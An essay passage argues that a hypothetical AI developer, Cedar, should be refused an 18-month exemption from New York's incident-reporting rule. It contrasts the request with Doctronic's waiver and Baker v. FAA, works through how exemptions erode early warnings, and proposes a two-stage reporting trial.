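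The quarterly summary is a poor substitute for incident reports. If incidents are spread evenly over the quarter, officials would learn of each one about 45 days late on average, too late to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. Cedar could promise to tell the office about urgent incidents immediately, but then it would still be reporting incidents. A sensor can replace a mirror because it does the same job, but the benefit of a reporting rule is the information itself, so an equal substitute has to deliver the same information at about the same time.

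Cedar's request is weakest on consent and compensation. New York's law is meant to help prevent catastrophes, and the victims of one might never have used Cedar's model or heard of the company. Money can't bring back people who died, and total claims could exceed what Cedar can pay. Survivors would also need to prove what went wrong, and the exemption would deprive officials of prompt reports that might help survivors prove it.

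Doctronic's waiver is easier to justify because the product is limited in scope. The software handles one prescription at a time, for a patient who has chosen to use it and can still sue. An error could kill someone, but it would be unlikely to injure thousands of people who were not patients. The waiver also gives the state evidence, because Doctronic has to send it monthly figures, whereas Cedar's waiver would remove evidence.

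Losing that evidence affects more than Cedar. Suppose five developers' models share a hidden flaw, and each developer has an independent 20% chance of an incident caused by the flaw in a given month. The chance that at least one developer has to report an incident that month is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If Cedar no longer reports promptly, the chance falls to about 59%. If three rivals then get the same relief, only one developer still reports promptly, and the chance falls to 20%.

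Equal access therefore makes this exemption more dangerous, even though fairness requires it. The office must either refuse the rivals and leave Cedar with a private advantage, or exempt them too and lose most of its early warnings. By contrast, an extra acne clinic in Utah exposes more patients to risk but doesn't stop the state from seeing what happens at the first one.

The missing reports would also distort comparisons. The developers with the most incidents have the strongest reason to seek relief, so reports from the remaining companies could make the industry look safer than it is. If incidents at Cedar became more frequent during the 18 months, officials would have no prompt, comparable reports showing the increase.

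Cedar could meet the condition on publication, because the office could publish its reasons and the terms while keeping technical weaknesses secret. A fixed end date is also easy to write, but Cedar would probably release several new models within 18 months, and the relief would cover systems that did not exist when the office approved it. The office could limit the relief to a named model, but Cedar might still dismantle its reporting team and later argue that rebuilding it would be too expensive, which is the kind of vested interest the FCC feared in WAIT's case.

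At the end of the 18 months, the office would have to write a general rule or end the relief, with little to base the choice on. In *Baker v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1990), airline pilots wanted an exemption from a rule that made them stop flying large airliners at 60. They offered expert opinion and anecdotes, but no persuasive statistics comparing the risks, and they lost. The rule had made such statistics hard to collect, because it kept older pilots from flying those planes. In Cedar's case, the exemption rather than the rule would prevent the office from collecting the figures it needs to judge the exemption.

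The office should refuse the request as written. It could run a trial of two-stage reporting, open to every developer. Each developer would send a brief notice within 72 hours, stating what happened and whether the danger continues, and a full explanation within 30 days. For the first six months, the office could check whether the brief notices leave out anything officials need at once. If they don't, it could ask the legislature to adopt the two stages for everyone. Cedar would get time to investigate, and officials would still get a warning from every developer within 72 hours.
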